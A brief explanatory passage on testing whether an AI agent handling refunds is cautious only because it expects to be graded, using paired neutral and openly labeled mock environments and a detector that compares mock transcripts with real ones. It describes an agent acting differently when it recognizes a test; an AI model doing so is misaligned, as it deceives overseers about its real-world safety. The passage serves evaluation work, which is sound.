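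An agent that is careful only because it expects to be graded could score well on safety in the mock and still issue double refunds in real use. To check for this, a developer can run the agent from the same starting state in two versions of the mock, one with neutral names and realistic delays and one openly labeled as a test. If the agent issues double refunds more often in the neutral version, its caution depends partly on the test cues. Equal rates are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the agent may have recognized both versions as tests. To help judge how likely that is, the developer can mix the neutral transcripts with transcripts of real refunds and see how well a detector tells them apart.
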